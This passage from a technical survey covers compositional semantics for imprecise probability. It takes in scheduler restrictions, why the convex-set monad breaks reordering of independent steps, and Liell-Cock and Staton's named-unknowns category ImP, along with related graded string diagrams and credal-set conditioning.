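The alternative is to limit the scheduler's information. Suppose Early runs in parallel with a guesser, which takes part in a and b and, after a but before b, guesses whether c or d will follow. A scheduler with full information can use whether Early is in u₁ or u₂ to make the guesser right with probability 1. With Late, the toss comes after the guess, so the guesser is right with probability ½. If the guesser is a separate machine without access to Early's state, the probability of 1 is needlessly high. A scheduler with only the guesser's information gives ½ in both cases, which removes the difference between Early and Late.

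This matters for security protocols, where a model that lets an opponent's choices depend on a secret bit would make every protocol look broken. Lynch describes two restrictions on schedulers. One fixes the order in which components act and lets an adversarial scheduler make the choices within each component. The other, used in task-structured probabilistic automata, fixes a global order of tasks regardless of what happens during the run, and a local scheduler chooses the action within each task. Lynch and collaborators used the second to verify basic security protocols. *Switched PIOA* (Cheung, Lynch and colleagues, 2006) bases parallel composition on distributed scheduling, and *Late Weak Bisimulation for Markov Automata* (2012) gives composition results for distributed schedulers with partial information. At the other extreme, the program logic in *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order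 Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* uses schedulers that track the full history of the run.

Bounds for restricted schedulers are sound only if the real components are as isolated as the model assumes. A timing leak that revealed Early's coin would make the bound of ½ wrong, but the bound of 1 would still hold.

Limiting the scheduler's information does not fix the N and N⁺ example either. The scheduler makes its only real decision, which branch to take, before the toss, and each state afterwards has just one move, so it never uses hidden information. The problem is that the scheduler chooses between d and e when N⁺ runs alone, but B chooses when N⁺ and B run together, so the model has to specify which component controls an action.

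De Alfaro, Henzinger and Jhala (2001), in *Compositional Methods for Probabilistic Systems*, do this by separating inputs from outputs and dividing the state into regions that behave independently. A scheduler for the whole system combines separate schedulers for the two components and the environment. The behaviours of the whole system then follow from those of its parts by a simple mathematical rule. If d and e are inputs, N and N⁺ already differ on their own. Branch 3 responds to d with f and to e with g, each with probability 1. If N takes branch 1 with probability p, it gives these two responses with probabilities p and 1 − p, which cannot both be 1.

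### Proofs about one component at a time

Some recent work proves bounds for each component separately instead of replacing components. In assume-guarantee reasoning, one proof shows that a component meets its requirement in any environment that satisfies some assumption, and another shows that the remaining components satisfy the assumption. This avoids building the full composition, whose number of states can be the product of the numbers of states in the components. Rules published in 2013 reduce such proofs for probabilistic automata to checking several objectives at once on individual components.

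*Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) extends this method to automata with unknown parameters, apparently for the first time, and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) continues the work. Probabilities in these automata are polynomials in the parameters, so an automaton can model a robot that has the same unknown chance of advancing on every attempt. The convex-set monad loses this connection between attempts.

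Another approach is to identify which ways of combining systems preserve trace equivalence. *Compositionality in Coalgebraic Trace Semantics* (2026) derives a rule format for operators that combine probabilistic transition systems. If an operator's rules fit the format, replacing a component with a trace-equivalent one cannot change the traces of the whole system. So far the result covers only systems that terminate with probability 1, because the semantics loses the probability of runs that never end.

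## When the order of independent choices matters

In the convex-set monad C, a scheduler can make an unknown choice depend on any random result that comes before it, but not on any that comes after. This causes trouble when two parts of a model are independent, because the modeller still has to write one of them first.

### Matching an unknown bit to a coin

A bit x is 0 or 1 with unknown odds, and z is the result of a fair coin toss, also recorded as 0 or 1. A program obtains both and returns whether they match. Neither step uses the other's result, so there are two ways to write it:

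```
bit first     x ← unknown;   z ← coin;      return (x = z)
coin first    z ← coin;      x ← unknown;   return (x = z)
```

This is the earlier guessing game, with x as the guess. The probability of a match is exactly ½ if the bit comes first, and anything from 0 to 1 if the coin does, because C's rule for sequencing then allows a different distribution of x for each value of z. With "yes" for a match, the two programs are

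```
bit first     (yes +_½ no) ⊕ (no +_½ yes)   =   yes +_½ no
coin first    (yes ⊕ no) +_½ (no ⊕ yes)     =   yes ⊕ no
```

An opponent who picks x sees the result of the coin flip only in the coin-first program. But z does not appear in the line "x ← unknown", so a reader of that program has no reason to think that the choice of x can depend on the coin.

A monad is commutative if two steps that do not use each other's results may run in either order with the same effect. D is commutative, because the probability of a pair of independent results is the same product either way. (For continuous distributions this is Fubini's theorem, which permits swapping two integrals.) P is commutative too, since the same pairs are possible in either order. C mixes averages with maxima, and these don't swap. For a payoff h(x, z), the upper expectations are

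```
bit first     the larger, over x, of   ½·h(x, 0) + ½·h(x, 1)
coin first    ½·(the larger, over x, of h(x, 0))  +  ½·(the larger, over x, of h(x, 1))
```

The coin-first value is never smaller, because each of its two maxima may use a different x. Moving a purely unknown choice ahead of a coin toss can therefore shrink the set of distributions but never enlarge it. This guarantee does not extend to steps that contain both kinds of choice. Suppose two players each toss a coin and name a bit. Whoever plays second can match the first player's coin every time, while the first player matches the second's coin only half the time. Swapping the order gives the advantage to the other player, so neither order's set of distributions contains the other's.

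### What a compositional language should allow

In 2024, Liell-Cock and Staton approached the problem by writing down what they wanted from a language for imprecise probability. Their tiny language has fair coins, unknown bits, variables that never change once set, and if-then-else. Each unknown bit comes from a fresh urn of unknown composition, which a program can draw from only once.

They want programs to be free to reorder independent steps and to drop steps whose results they never use:

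```
reordering    x ← t;  y ← u;  v   =   y ← u;  x ← t;  v     if t does not use y and u does not use x
discarding    x ← t;  u           =   u                     if u does not use x
```

With these rules, a data-flow diagram is enough to specify a program. A line from one box to another shows that the second step uses the first one's output, and steps with no path between them can run in any order. Discarding would fail for a step that might have no result, such as a choice from the empty set.

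They also want the usual reasoning about if-then-else, and in particular the rule that if both branches begin with the same step, it can move in front:

```
hoisting      if b then (x ← t; u) else (x ← t; v)   =   x ← t;  (if b then u else v)     if b does not use x
```

Programmers often use hoisting to remove duplicated code. Hoisting holds for any monad on ordinary sets, including C. Discarding also holds for C because its sets are never empty, so reordering is the only one of the three rules that fails for C.

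### One unknown bit or two

Two short programs show that no model can satisfy all three rules. In these programs, G(x) stands for "if x then red else green" and B(x) stands for "if x then red else blue".

```
shared bit      x ← unknown;                 z ← coin;   if z then G(x) else B(x)
separate bits   x ← unknown;  y ← unknown;   z ← coin;   if z then G(x) else B(y)
```

In the shared-bit program, red is certain if x is true, and a fair toss decides between green and blue if x is false. Green and blue are therefore always equally likely, and the credal set is the earlier segment r ⊕ (g +_½ b). With separate bits, x can be true and y false, which gives red and blue probability ½ each, a distribution outside the segment. The four combinations of x and y give the corners of the earlier quadrilateral, which had the same bounds on events as the segment but different bounds on a bet.

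Yet the three rules turn one program into the other:

```
    x ← unknown;  z ← coin;  if z then G(x) else B(x)

=   z ← coin;  x ← unknown;  if z then G(x) else B(x)

reordering
=   z ← coin;  if z then (x ← unknown; G(x))
                    else (x ← unknown; B(x))

hoisting, in reverse
=   z ← coin;  if z then (x ← unknown; G(x))
                    else (y ← unknown; B(y))

renaming a variable
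=   z ← coin;  if z then (x ← unknown; y ← unknown; G(x))
                    else (x ← unknown; y ← unknown; B(y))

discarding, in reverse
=   z ← coin;  x ← unknown;  y ← unknown;  if z then G(x) else B(y)

hoisting
=   x ← unknown;  y ← unknown;  z ← coin;  if z then G(x) else B(y)

reordering
```

Liell-Cock and Staton trace the problem to the third program, where each branch has its own "x ← unknown" and it is unclear whether the branches draw from the same urn or from different ones. The step that produces this program assumes one urn, but the next step assumes two. In C there are two, so the first step of the derivation already turns the segment into the quadrilateral, and the remaining five steps change nothing.

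In ordinary probability, the same derivation doesn't change the result. If x and y are coins that come up true with a known probability p, both programs give red probability p, and green and blue (1 − p)/2 each. Each run uses only one of the two coins, and they have the same distribution, so it doesn't matter which. The result is also unchanged without chance, because if z is unknown too, both programs allow all three colours. Combining an unknown bit with a fair coin is different because x and y may then have different distributions, which a shared bit rules out.

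### How an unknown choice turns into a fair coin

The algebra is shorter than the programs. Reordering a coin toss and an unknown choice gives the exchange equation

```
(s ⊕ t) +_½ (u ⊕ v)  =  (s +_½ u) ⊕ (t +_½ v)
```

and discarding gives x ⊕ x = x and x +_½ x = x, because a choice between two identical continuations is a step whose result is never used. If both operations are also symmetric, they must be the same operation:

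```
x ⊕ y  =  (x ⊕ y) +_½ (x ⊕ y)        idempotence of +_½
       =  (x ⊕ y) +_½ (y ⊕ x)        symmetry of ⊕
       =  (x +_½ y) ⊕ (y +_½ x)      exchange
       =  (x +_½ y) ⊕ (x +_½ y)      symmetry of +_½
       =  x +_½ y                    idempotence of ⊕
```

If x is "yes" and y is "no", the second line is the coin-first program and the third is the bit-first program. C satisfies every equation here except exchange. Liell-Cock and Staton compare the argument to Eckmann and Hilton's classic proof that two operations with such an exchange equation are the same if each has a neutral element. The argument here uses idempotence and symmetry instead of neutral elements.

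The damage spreads beyond fair coins. If exchange holds for every +_p, then

```
x ⊕ (y +_p z)  =  (x +_p x) ⊕ (y +_p z)  =  (x ⊕ y) +_p (x ⊕ z)
```

This is the reversed distributive equation, which makes all the operations +_p the same. The theory would then have only one operation, and its expressions would show which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. With p = ½ and red, green and blue for x, y and z, the equation makes the segment equal to the quadrilateral.

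A monad whose operations each have finitely many arguments is commutative exactly when all the operations exchange with one another. *Algebraic Language Theory with Effects* (2024) states this when it lists C as non-commutative. nLab uses three outcomes to prove that C fails this condition. The expression (x +_½ z) ⊕ (y +_½ x) gives x probability exactly ½, but exchanging the operations gives (x ⊕ y) +_½ (z ⊕ x), which allows x any probability from 0 to 1.

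C has only a weak distributive law, but even a full one does not guarantee a commutative composite. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that sets of indexed valuations and distributions over multisets both come from full distributive laws between commutative monads, yet neither composite is commutative. With indexed valuations, a later choice can still depend on the coin's outcome. With multisets, the left side of the exchange equation has one coin toss for the whole collection, while the right side has a separate toss for each member. They conclude that distributive laws may be the wrong starting point for designing a language in which the order of independent steps doesn't matter.

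### Diagrams with two meanings

A Markov category is a setting for probability-like processes that can be drawn as boxes connected by wires. We can connect boxes in sequence, put them side by side, copy a wire, or end a wire by discarding its value. Two drawings represent the same process if we can turn one into the other by sliding boxes along their wires. Any commutative monad that permits discarding, such as D or the monad of non-empty subsets, gives a Markov category whose boxes are the monad's uncertain steps.

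The steps of C also form a category, its Kleisli category, so they can be composed in sequence. Putting boxes side by side does not work, because it requires a rule that combines a credal set for X and one for Y into a credal set for the pair. Owen Lynch (2024) describes several natural rules in a post on *Compositional imprecise probability* and says that none meets all the conditions.

The obvious rule allows only joint distributions in which the two quantities are independent, and it gives the matching-bit program the answer ½. But if the coin's box moves slightly to the left, so that the toss comes first, C's rule for sequencing lets the bit depend on the coin, and the answer changes. Another rule allows every joint distribution whose marginals for X and Y are permitted. It is symmetric, but it lets two fair coins tossed in different rooms match with any probability from 0 to 1, so it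 is wrong even when both distributions are known exactly. Other rules are asymmetric and depend on which quantity comes first.

No undiscovered rule can make C meet Liell-Cock and Staton's requirements either. They show that these requirements correspond exactly to Markov categories with well-behaved case distinctions. C has the case distinctions, but if it were such a Markov category, the derivation would hold and the segment would equal the quadrilateral, which it does not.

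When order matters, a string diagram no longer determines a unique answer. If it shows two unconnected sensors side by side, one with an unknown fault and one with a random fault, the bounds on the probability that they agree depend on which sensor the software evaluates first. The modeller can fix the order by threading an extra wire through every uncertain box, which restores a unique meaning. But then the diagram no longer shows any two uncertain boxes as independent, and an analyst cannot rearrange one part without checking what comes before it. Researchers have used proofs that rely only on sliding boxes to derive theorems about conditional independence for many kinds of probability at once, but these proofs do not carry over to C.

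### A mistaken lemma

The failure of commutativity is easy to miss. Bart Jacobs constructed his version of the convex-set monad in 2008 and included a lemma that it was commutative. Liell-Cock and Staton noticed that their derivation contradicts the lemma, and Plummer and Cîrstea (2025), in *Traces via Strategies in Two-Player Games*, found the error independently.

Plummer and Cîrstea study games between a controller and its environment, and their counterexample needs no probabilities. The controller picks x₁ or x₂, and the environment picks y₁ or y₂. If the controller moves first, it can guarantee x₁ or guarantee x₂, but the environment then chooses freely between y₁ and y₂. If the environment moves first, the controller can also guarantee that the two subscripts match, or that they differ. This is the matching-bit program with an opponent in place of the coin. Plummer and Cîrstea note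 that the counterexample also works when the environment is random.

A standard theorem defines the traces of a system when a monad describes its uncertainty and interacts properly with the shape of a single step. If the monad is commutative, a large class of shapes qualifies automatically. Without commutativity, the paper restricts the theorem to steps that produce an observation and then either stop or continue in one new state. No step may split into two continuing processes, so there is no need to choose which to run first. The main result still holds under this restriction, and the traces computed this way are exactly the collections of finished plays that some controller strategy can force.

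Gibbons and Hinze also made a reordering error in 2011, when they proposed a faulty axiom that lets a program toss a coin either before or after running another command. In *Reasoning about Probability and Nondeterminism*, Abou-Saleh, Cheung and Gibbons admit that they had got the laws wrong in the past, and propose a diagrammatic notation based on linear algebra to make such errors easier to catch.

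### When the order should matter

Reordering would be a mistake in program refinement, where a nondeterministic choice is left to whoever completes the program. If the coin-first program is a specification, the programmer may replace "x ← unknown" with "x ← 0", but also with "x ← z", because z already has a value. If reordering were valid, the specification would guarantee a match with probability exactly ½, and a programmer who wrote "x ← z" would violate it by making a permitted replacement. Liell-Cock and Staton accept that their requirements may matter less in this setting.

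Similarly, *Denotational Semantics for Probabilistic and Concurrent Programs* (2025) uses convex sets for concurrency, with nondeterminism representing the scheduler's choice of which thread runs next. An operating system makes that choice while the threads are running and may base it on what they have done so far, so bounds that ignore this possibility would be unsafe.

The case for C is much weaker when the unknown choice stands for ignorance. McIver and Morgan recommend combining the two kinds of choice for this purpose too. Instead of calling a real coin fair "with probability 95%", they would say that it refines a coin within 5% of being fair. Suppose such a coin lands heads with some fixed probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and we compare it with a fair coin. The two agree with probability exactly ½, whatever the bias. If the program tosses the fair coin first, however, C gives a range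 from 0.45 to 0.55, because it allows the other coin's bias to depend on the result of that toss. The range is sound, but it is wider than necessary because the bias of a real coin cannot change in this way.

The same question arises for the language noDice, whose nondeterministic coin flips have no names. Liell-Cock and Staton consider it a drawback that independent choices in noDice can't always be reordered. But in noDice's runway example, the driver can presumably see where the vehicle is before choosing a speed, so the example needs an unknown choice that can depend on earlier random events.

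One can model ignorance in C without the loose bounds by making all the unknown choices at the start of the program, before any coin is tossed. This works as long as one person writes the whole program. It fails for a library routine that contains its own unknown choice, because a program that calls the routine after a coin toss also makes the choice after the toss. Liell-Cock and Staton also consider keeping reordering and giving up hoisting, which could suit a language for connecting finished models that has no general if-then-else. They prefer to keep both by naming each unknown choice, so that two branches can refer to the same one.

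## Naming the unknown choices: graded Markov categories

In Liell-Cock and Staton's proposal, every unknown choice has a name. The command "x ← unknown(a)" sets x to the value of a, which is either true or false, and any other branch that mentions a gets the same value. A setting fixes the value of every name. Once we know the setting, only chance is left, so the program has an ordinary distribution over outcomes. A program with names A is therefore a function from settings of A to distributions:

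```
T_A(X)  =  all functions from settings of A to D(X)
```

With k names there are 2ᵏ settings, and we can write the function as a matrix with one column for each.

Take the program that compares an unknown bit with a fair coin:

```
x ← unknown(a);   z ← coin;   return (x = z)
```

The coin matches a with probability ½, whether a is true or false. Tossing the coin first doesn't change either column, so the answer is ½ in both orders.

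To recover a credal set, suppose the setting is random, with some distribution p. Averaging the columns with the weights in p gives one distribution over outcomes. Since nothing is known about p, we allow every p, and the credal set consists of all mixtures of the columns.

### One name and two names

The shared-bit and separate-bits programs now differ in the names they use:

```
one name     z ← coin;   if z then (x ← unknown(a); G(x))  else (y ← unknown(a); B(y))
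two names    z ← coin;   if z then (x ← unknown(a); G(x))  else (y ← unknown(b); B(y))
```

As before, "true" gives red in both branches, and "false" gives green in the first and blue in the second. The matrices are

```
            one name                     two names
            a true   a false             both true   only a   only b   neither
red           1        0                     1          ½        ½        0
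green         0        ½                     0          0        ½        ½
blue          0        ½                     0          ½        0        ½
```

For example, if only a is true, the first branch returns red and the second returns blue, so red and blue each have probability ½. The two columns on the left are the ends of the segment r ⊕ (g +_½ b), and the four on the right are the corners of the quadrilateral.

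### Composing on disjoint names

For a fixed set of names A, T_A is an ordinary monad. It is commutative and permits discarding, so it already satisfies the rules that C breaks. But a fixed set of names is awkward for large models, because if two people write components separately and both call a choice "a", joining the components silently makes their unknowns equal.

Liell-Cock and Staton therefore use a graded monad, a family of constructions T_A with one member for each set of names. The unit turns an outcome into a program with no names. Sequencing requires the two steps to have disjoint names, and the result uses both sets. If the first step t has names A, and the second step f has names B, then

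```
(t then f)(α, β)  =  Σ_x  t(α)(x) · f(x)(β)
```

where α is a setting of A and β a setting of B. The same β applies at every intermediate state x, whereas C picks a separate distribution at each one. The monad laws hold as before, with the names joined at each step.

Names that clash need to be renamed first. Suppose a library routine for one move of a robot contains an unknown choice called "f", and a program calls the routine twice. The program can rename the choice "move1.f" in one call and "move2.f" in the other. In general, any one-to-one map from A into a set B turns a program with names A into one with names B, whose behavior does not depend on the extra names in B. Renaming can repeat or reorder columns but never removes one, so the credal set stays the same.

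Named choices also solve the problem with library routines that contain unknown choices, because a program can call such a routine after a coin toss without letting the choice depend on the toss. For example, a coin with an unknown fixed bias between 0.45 and 0.55 agrees with a fair coin with probability exactly ½, whichever is tossed first. C had given a range from 0.45 to 0.55 when the fair coin was tossed first.

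No path through a program is allowed to draw the same name twice. In their 2026 paper, Liell-Cock and Staton explain that "y ← unknown(a); z ← unknown(a)" would be ambiguous. It could mean that y and z are the same bit, or that they are separate draws with the same unknown bias. A programmer who wants the same bit can use y again.

### The category ImP

ImP, short for "imprecise probability", is the graded Markov category that Liell-Cock and Staton build from these programs. Its objects are finite sets. A step from X to Y has a grade, a finite set G of settings, and assigns a distribution on Y to each pair of a setting in G and an input in X. A step with one setting is an ordinary matrix of conditional probabilities. When two steps are composed, in sequence or side by side, the grade of the result is the set of pairs of their settings. This can enlarge the set of settings, which is why ImP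 needs grades and an ordinary Markov category does not.

Regrading changes the grade of a step and generalises renaming. To regrade from G to a new set of settings H, we give a rule that maps each setting in H to a setting in G, possibly at random. The rule must be surjective, here meaning that for every setting in G, some setting in H maps to it with certainty. Regrading therefore keeps every old column, and any new column is a mixture of old ones. For example, it can add a third column, x +_p y, to a program with columns "certain x" and "certain y". The convexity law makes the original and regraded programs equal in C, but in ImP they remain different programs with the same credal set.

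ImP also has well-behaved case distinctions. Two branches with the same grade combine into one step with that grade, so they can share an unknown choice. If one branch uses fewer names, regrading adds the missing names to its grade, and the branch leaves them unused.

### How the equations avoid the collapse

In algebraic form, each name a has its own operation ⊕_a, where x ⊕_a y means x if a is true and y if a is false. ImP satisfies all of the following equations:

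```
x ⊕_a x  =  x
x +_½ x  =  x
x +_½ y  =  y +_½ x
(u ⊕_a v) +_½ (x ⊕_a y)  =  (u +_½ x) ⊕_a (v +_½ y)
(u ⊕_b v) ⊕_a (x ⊕_b y)  =  (u ⊕_a x) ⊕_b (v ⊕_a y)
x ⊕_a y  =  flip_a(y ⊕_a x)
```

Here flip_a is the regrading that exchanges "true" and "false" for a. Without it, symmetry would fail, because when a is true, x ⊕_a y gives x but y ⊕_a x gives y.

The proof that made ⊕ equal to +_½ now stops after two steps:

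```
x ⊕_a y  =  (x ⊕_a y) +_½ (x ⊕_a y)            idempotence of +_½
         =  (x ⊕_a y) +_½ flip_a(y ⊕_a x)      symmetry of ⊕_a
```

The next step would be to exchange the two operations, but the flip applies to only one side of the coin toss. If we dropped the flip, we would get (x ⊕_a y) +_½ (y ⊕_a x), which equals x +_½ y for both values of a and is therefore a different program.

The equation x ⊕_a (y +_½ z) = (x ⊕_a y) +_½ (x ⊕_a z) also holds, although its unnamed version caused problems. With red, green and blue for x, y and z, both sides are the segment, because a has the same value in both brackets on the right. Getting the quadrilateral would require replacing the second a with b, which no equation permits. The six-step derivation from the shared bit to separate bits fails for the same reason. It renames the variable x to y in one branch, which is still allowed, but y continues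 to refer to the choice a.

### Forgetting the names gives tighter bounds than C

Suppose we compute with names throughout and convert to a credal set only at the end. Liell-Cock and Staton's first theorem compares the result with converting every step separately and composing in C:

```
forget(t then f)   ⊆   forget(t) then forget(f)
```

The proof rewrites composition in C as composition with extra names. If there are m intermediate states, C behaves as though each state had its own copy of the second step's names B. The settings in which all m copies agree are exactly the settings of the named program. Every column of the named program is therefore also available in C, which proves the inclusion.

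Only settings in which the copies disagree can make C's set larger. For the set to grow, some setting of the first step must give positive probability to at least two intermediate states at which the second step's unknowns matter. In the two-branch program, the intermediate state is the result of the coin flip. The program's two copies of a can disagree, which adds the distributions ½r + ½g and ½r + ½b and turns the segment into the quadrilateral.

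The robot whose chance of advancing lies between 0.5 and 0.7 is another example. Give each move one name, which decides whether the chance is 0.5 or 0.7 at whichever position the robot has reached. There are four settings:

| Chance on the first move | Chance on the second move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | (0.15, 0.50, 0.35) |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | (0.15, 0.50, 0.35) |
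| 0.7 | 0.7 | (0.09, 0.42, 0.49) |

The credal set is a triangle inside C's hexagon. The probability of ending at position 1 is between 0.42 and 0.50, compared with 0.36 to 0.60 in C. The bounds on reaching the destination, 0.25 and 0.49, are the same in both.

The narrower bounds are safe only if the unknown choice cannot depend on the outcome of chance. If an opponent sees where the robot is before setting the second probability, the hexagon is correct and the triangle leaves out possible results. A modeller can still represent this opponent by using a different name at each position, which reproduces C's answer.

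### Why no further identification is possible

Many different programs in ImP have the same credal set. For instance, yes ⊕_a no and no ⊕_a yes both allow "yes" to have any probability from 0 to 1. The second theorem shows that no simpler theory can treat such programs as equal while keeping the same grades, preserving the structure of a graded Markov category with case distinctions, and still determining the credal set of every complete program.

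The proof puts a program f into a larger program that also reveals the setting:

```
z ← coin;   if z then (run f) else (return the current setting)
```

Suppose f has m settings. The larger program adds m new outcomes, one for each setting, and its column for setting i is an even mixture of f's column for i and the new outcome i. Each of these m columns is a corner of the larger program's credal set, because it gives positive probability to a new outcome that has probability zero in every other column. That outcome also identifies the corner's setting, so we can recover every column of f from the credal set.

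Suppose a simpler theory treated f and g as equal. Since it preserves composition, it would also have to treat the two larger programs as equal, and they would have the same credal set. But that credal set determines all the columns, so f and g must already have been equal.

A bet on the larger program distinguishes yes ⊕_a no from no ⊕_a yes. The bet pays 1 if the outcome is "yes" or "a is true", and 0 otherwise. With yes ⊕_a no, the expected payoff is 1 if a is true and 0 if a is false. With no ⊕_a yes, it is ½ in both cases. The two programs are interchangeable when nothing else mentions a, but not inside a program that uses a elsewhere.

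The second theorem also explains why the first has an inclusion instead of an equality. If forgetting the names always preserved composition exactly, credal sets would provide the simpler theory that the second theorem rules out.

### Two ways to forget the names

Forgetting names is straightforward for a complete program with no inputs. Two such programs have the same credal set exactly when regrading can turn a third program into each of them. The third program can be one whose columns are the corners of the shared credal set, since every column of the original two is a mixture of these corners.

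When a program has an input z, we must decide whether the regrading may depend on z. Compare

```
s     x ← unknown(a);   return x
t     x ← unknown(a);   return (x = z)
```

If z is true, t returns x, as s does. If z is false, t returns the opposite of x, and flipping a turns t into s. So for every value of z there is a regrading that makes s and t equal, but no single regrading works for both values.

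One option is to treat programs as equal if, for every input, some regrading makes them equal. This identifies s with t and leads to C, but it loses reordering, because a regrading that depends on z amounts to a choice made after seeing z. If z is a fair coin, t returns "true" with probability ½ whatever a is, but if we replace t with s, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

The other option is to require one regrading that works for every input. This distinguishes s from t and preserves reordering, but Liell-Cock and Staton show that it breaks the usual reasoning about if-then-else. The identification makes "x ← unknown(a); B(x)" equal to "x ← unknown(b); B(x)", so we can no longer tell which choice a branch uses. The one-name and two-name programs then have the same branches, although one gives the segment and the other the quadrilateral. If we fix this by giving every branch its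 own unknowns, we can no longer move a shared unknown choice in front of the if-then-else.

### String diagrams with wires for unknowns

*Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) turns this kind of model into a system of diagrams. Inputs enter a box on the left, outputs leave on the right, and wires at the bottom carry the unknown bits.

They apply the system to a binary version of ImP, called BImP, in which all data consist of bits. A step with n input bits, m output bits and k unknown bits is a list of 2ᵏ matrices, each giving the probabilities of the 2ᵐ outputs for each of the 2ⁿ inputs. For example, a step with no inputs and one unknown bit that gives either a certain "true" or a fair coin toss is a list of two single-column matrices. They restrict the data to bits because a complete set of axioms was already known for matrices whose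 dimensions are powers of two, but not for matrices of every size with this kind of parallel composition.

The diagrams for known chances use boxes for copying a bit, discarding it, "and", "not", and a coin with any known bias. Sarkis and Zanasi add one box, which turns an unknown bit from a bottom wire into an ordinary output. This box needs two new rules. Discarding its output is the same as not using the unknown bit, and crossing the outputs of two such boxes is the same as crossing their bottom wires. With these rules the axioms are complete, meaning that two diagrams denote the same list of matrices exactly when the axioms can turn one into the other. Completeness follows from a general theorem that, under mild conditions, combines axioms for the basic processes with axioms for the grades.

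For example, we can prove with diagrams that a program may drop a step t whose result it never uses. In the diagrams below, ● copies a wire, ■ discards one, and u is the rest of the program. The unknown bits of t and u are a and b, respectively.

```
(1)   in ──●──[ u ]── out
           │    │
           │    b
           │
           └──[ t ]──■
                │
                a

(2)   in ──●──[ u ]── out
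           │    │
           │    b
           │
           └──■            a ──■

(3)   in ─────[ u ]── out
                │
                b          a ──■
```

We get from (1) to (2) by sliding the discard leftwards through t, one box at a time. Discarding a coin's result removes the coin, discarding the output of an "and" discards both of its inputs, and discarding an unknown bit leaves its bottom wire unused. This leaves only a discard on t's input and another on a. We get from (2) to (3) by the rule that copying a wire and discarding one copy leaves a plain wire. The result is u with an extra unknown bit that it ignores, which is u up to regrading. Sarkis and Zanasi prove in the same way that independent steps can be swapped.

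Hoisting fails in their language because every unknown choice is new unless the program stores its result in a variable. An if-then-else adds the unknown bits of its two branches. If both branches begin with the same step with k unknown bits, its two copies contribute 2k, but moving the step before the if-then-else leaves only k. BImP lacks the case distinctions that let branches share a grade in ImP. Sarkis and Zanasi suggest adding them by combining their diagrams with existing graphical languages for case distinctions.

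Sarkis and Zanasi also study what happens when the bottom wires are erased, which makes two boxes equal whenever a chain of regradings connects them. No regrading in the chain may depend on the input, so this is a general form of the second way to forget names. Erasing the wires preserves sequencing and parallel composition. In one application, the bottom wires carry random noise instead of unknown bits. One diagram adds a standard normal variable to x, and another adds the sum of two independent standard normal variables divided by √2. The diagrams are different but describe the same random process. Erasing the wires makes them equal, and Sarkis and Zanasi use this to derive a known set of axioms for Gaussian processes in a new way.

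In another application, a bottom wire determines whether there is an intervention in a causal model. Suppose hidden factors influence both smoking and cancer, and smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs. One setting of the wire leaves the model alone. The others cut the link from the hidden factors to smoking and make the person smoke with a chosen probability. These settings represent actions an experimenter could take, not ignorance, but they compose like unknown bits. Sarkis and Zanasi prove that in models of this shape, the distribution without intervention determines the distribution under each of these interventions, provided that every combination of observed values has positive probability.

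### Other categorical accounts

*A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks* (Aambø, 2026) starts from the problem of combining evidence about a single statement. An epistemic calculus is an ordered collection of degrees of belief with an operation that fuses two of them. In the calculus for interval probabilities, fusing two intervals means taking their intersection. If one source puts the statement's probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.9, the fused interval is [0.5, 0.6]. The interval [0, 1] represents total ignorance and changes nothing when fused with another. The definition allows only non-empty intervals, so contradictory reports, such as [0.1, 0.2] and [0.5, 0.6], have no fused value.

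Aambø proves that some attractive properties of fusion conflict. For example, no non-trivial calculus in which every set of beliefs has a least upper bound can have all three of the following:

- Fusing in new evidence never weakens a belief.
- If x is at most as strong as y after both are fused with the same evidence, it was at most as strong before.
- For any beliefs y and z, there is a strongest x whose fusion with y is at most z.

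This approach mostly complements ImP. Fusion combines two opinions about one statement into a single opinion, while ImP describes how uncertainty passes through a sequence of steps.

*Composable Uncertainty in Symmetric Monoidal Categories for Design Problems (Extended Version)* (2025) is closer in aim, since it concerns composable uncertainty in engineering design. Liell-Cock and Staton also point to recent work by Stein and Samuelson that combines unknown quantities with Gaussian probability, and leave the comparison with their own model for future work.

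### What names do not settle

ImP covers only finite sets of outcomes and finitely many unknown choices. A loop with no fixed limit could make an unknown choice on every pass, so it would need infinitely many names, and its credal set might have infinitely many corners. Liell-Cock and Staton leave loops, continuous outcomes and the use of functions as values for future work. They also leave open how far their theorems depend on the regradings that ImP allows.

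The modeller still has to decide which unknowns are shared, and a wrong decision can make the bounds unsound. A name stands for a single draw from an urn of unknown composition, so sharing a name is not the same as sharing an unknown probability. Suppose the robot's chance of advancing is fixed across attempts at an unknown value between 0.5 and 0.7. Using one name for both moves, by drawing a bit once and using it twice, models the chance as either 0.5 on both moves or 0.7 on both. The resulting credal set is the segment from (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) to (0.09, 0.42, 0.49), which excludes the distribution for a constant chance of 0.6, (0.16, 0.48, 0.36). Using a separate name for each move gives the triangle, which contains the distribution for every constant chance in the range. It also contains distributions that no constant chance produces, such as (0.15, 0.50, 0.35), so its bounds are sound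 but can be loose.

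## Updating a set of distributions on evidence

The credal sets so far describe what may happen before anyone observes anything. Suppose we then learn that an event B has occurred. To condition a single distribution p on B, we delete the outcomes outside B and divide the remaining probabilities by p(B) so that they sum to 1. The generalised Bayes rule conditions every member of a credal set this way and collects the results. The 3.6% bound for the vehicle on the runway, which noDice computes from the sensor's readings, is a conditional probability of this kind.

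A member with p(B) = 0 has no conditional distribution, because computing it would require dividing by zero. Liell-Cock and Staton discard such members, since a distribution that rules out what has just happened cannot be the true one. All other members stay in the set and are treated equally, even if one gave the evidence a probability of one in a billion and another gave it a probability of one.

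Conditioning keeps a convex set of distributions convex. If a mixture gives weights a and 1 − a to p and q, conditioning it on an event B gives a mixture of p(· | B) and q(· | B), with weights proportional to a·p(B) and (1 − a)·q(B). To update the whole set, it is therefore enough to condition its corners.

### The imprecise two-child problem

Liell-Cock and Staton illustrate the rule with a family that has one human child and one adopted from another planet. The human child is a boy with probability ½, and nothing is known about the sex of the adopted child. The problem is to find the probability that both are boys, given that at least one is.

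| | Alien child is a boy | Alien child is a girl |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one boy | 1 | ½ |
| Probability of two boys | ½ | 0 |
| Probability of two boys, given at least one | ½ | 0 |

The answer is the interval [0, ½]. If the alien child is a boy with probability q, the conditional probability is q/(1 + q). At q = ½ this gives 1/3, the answer to the classic puzzle about two human children.

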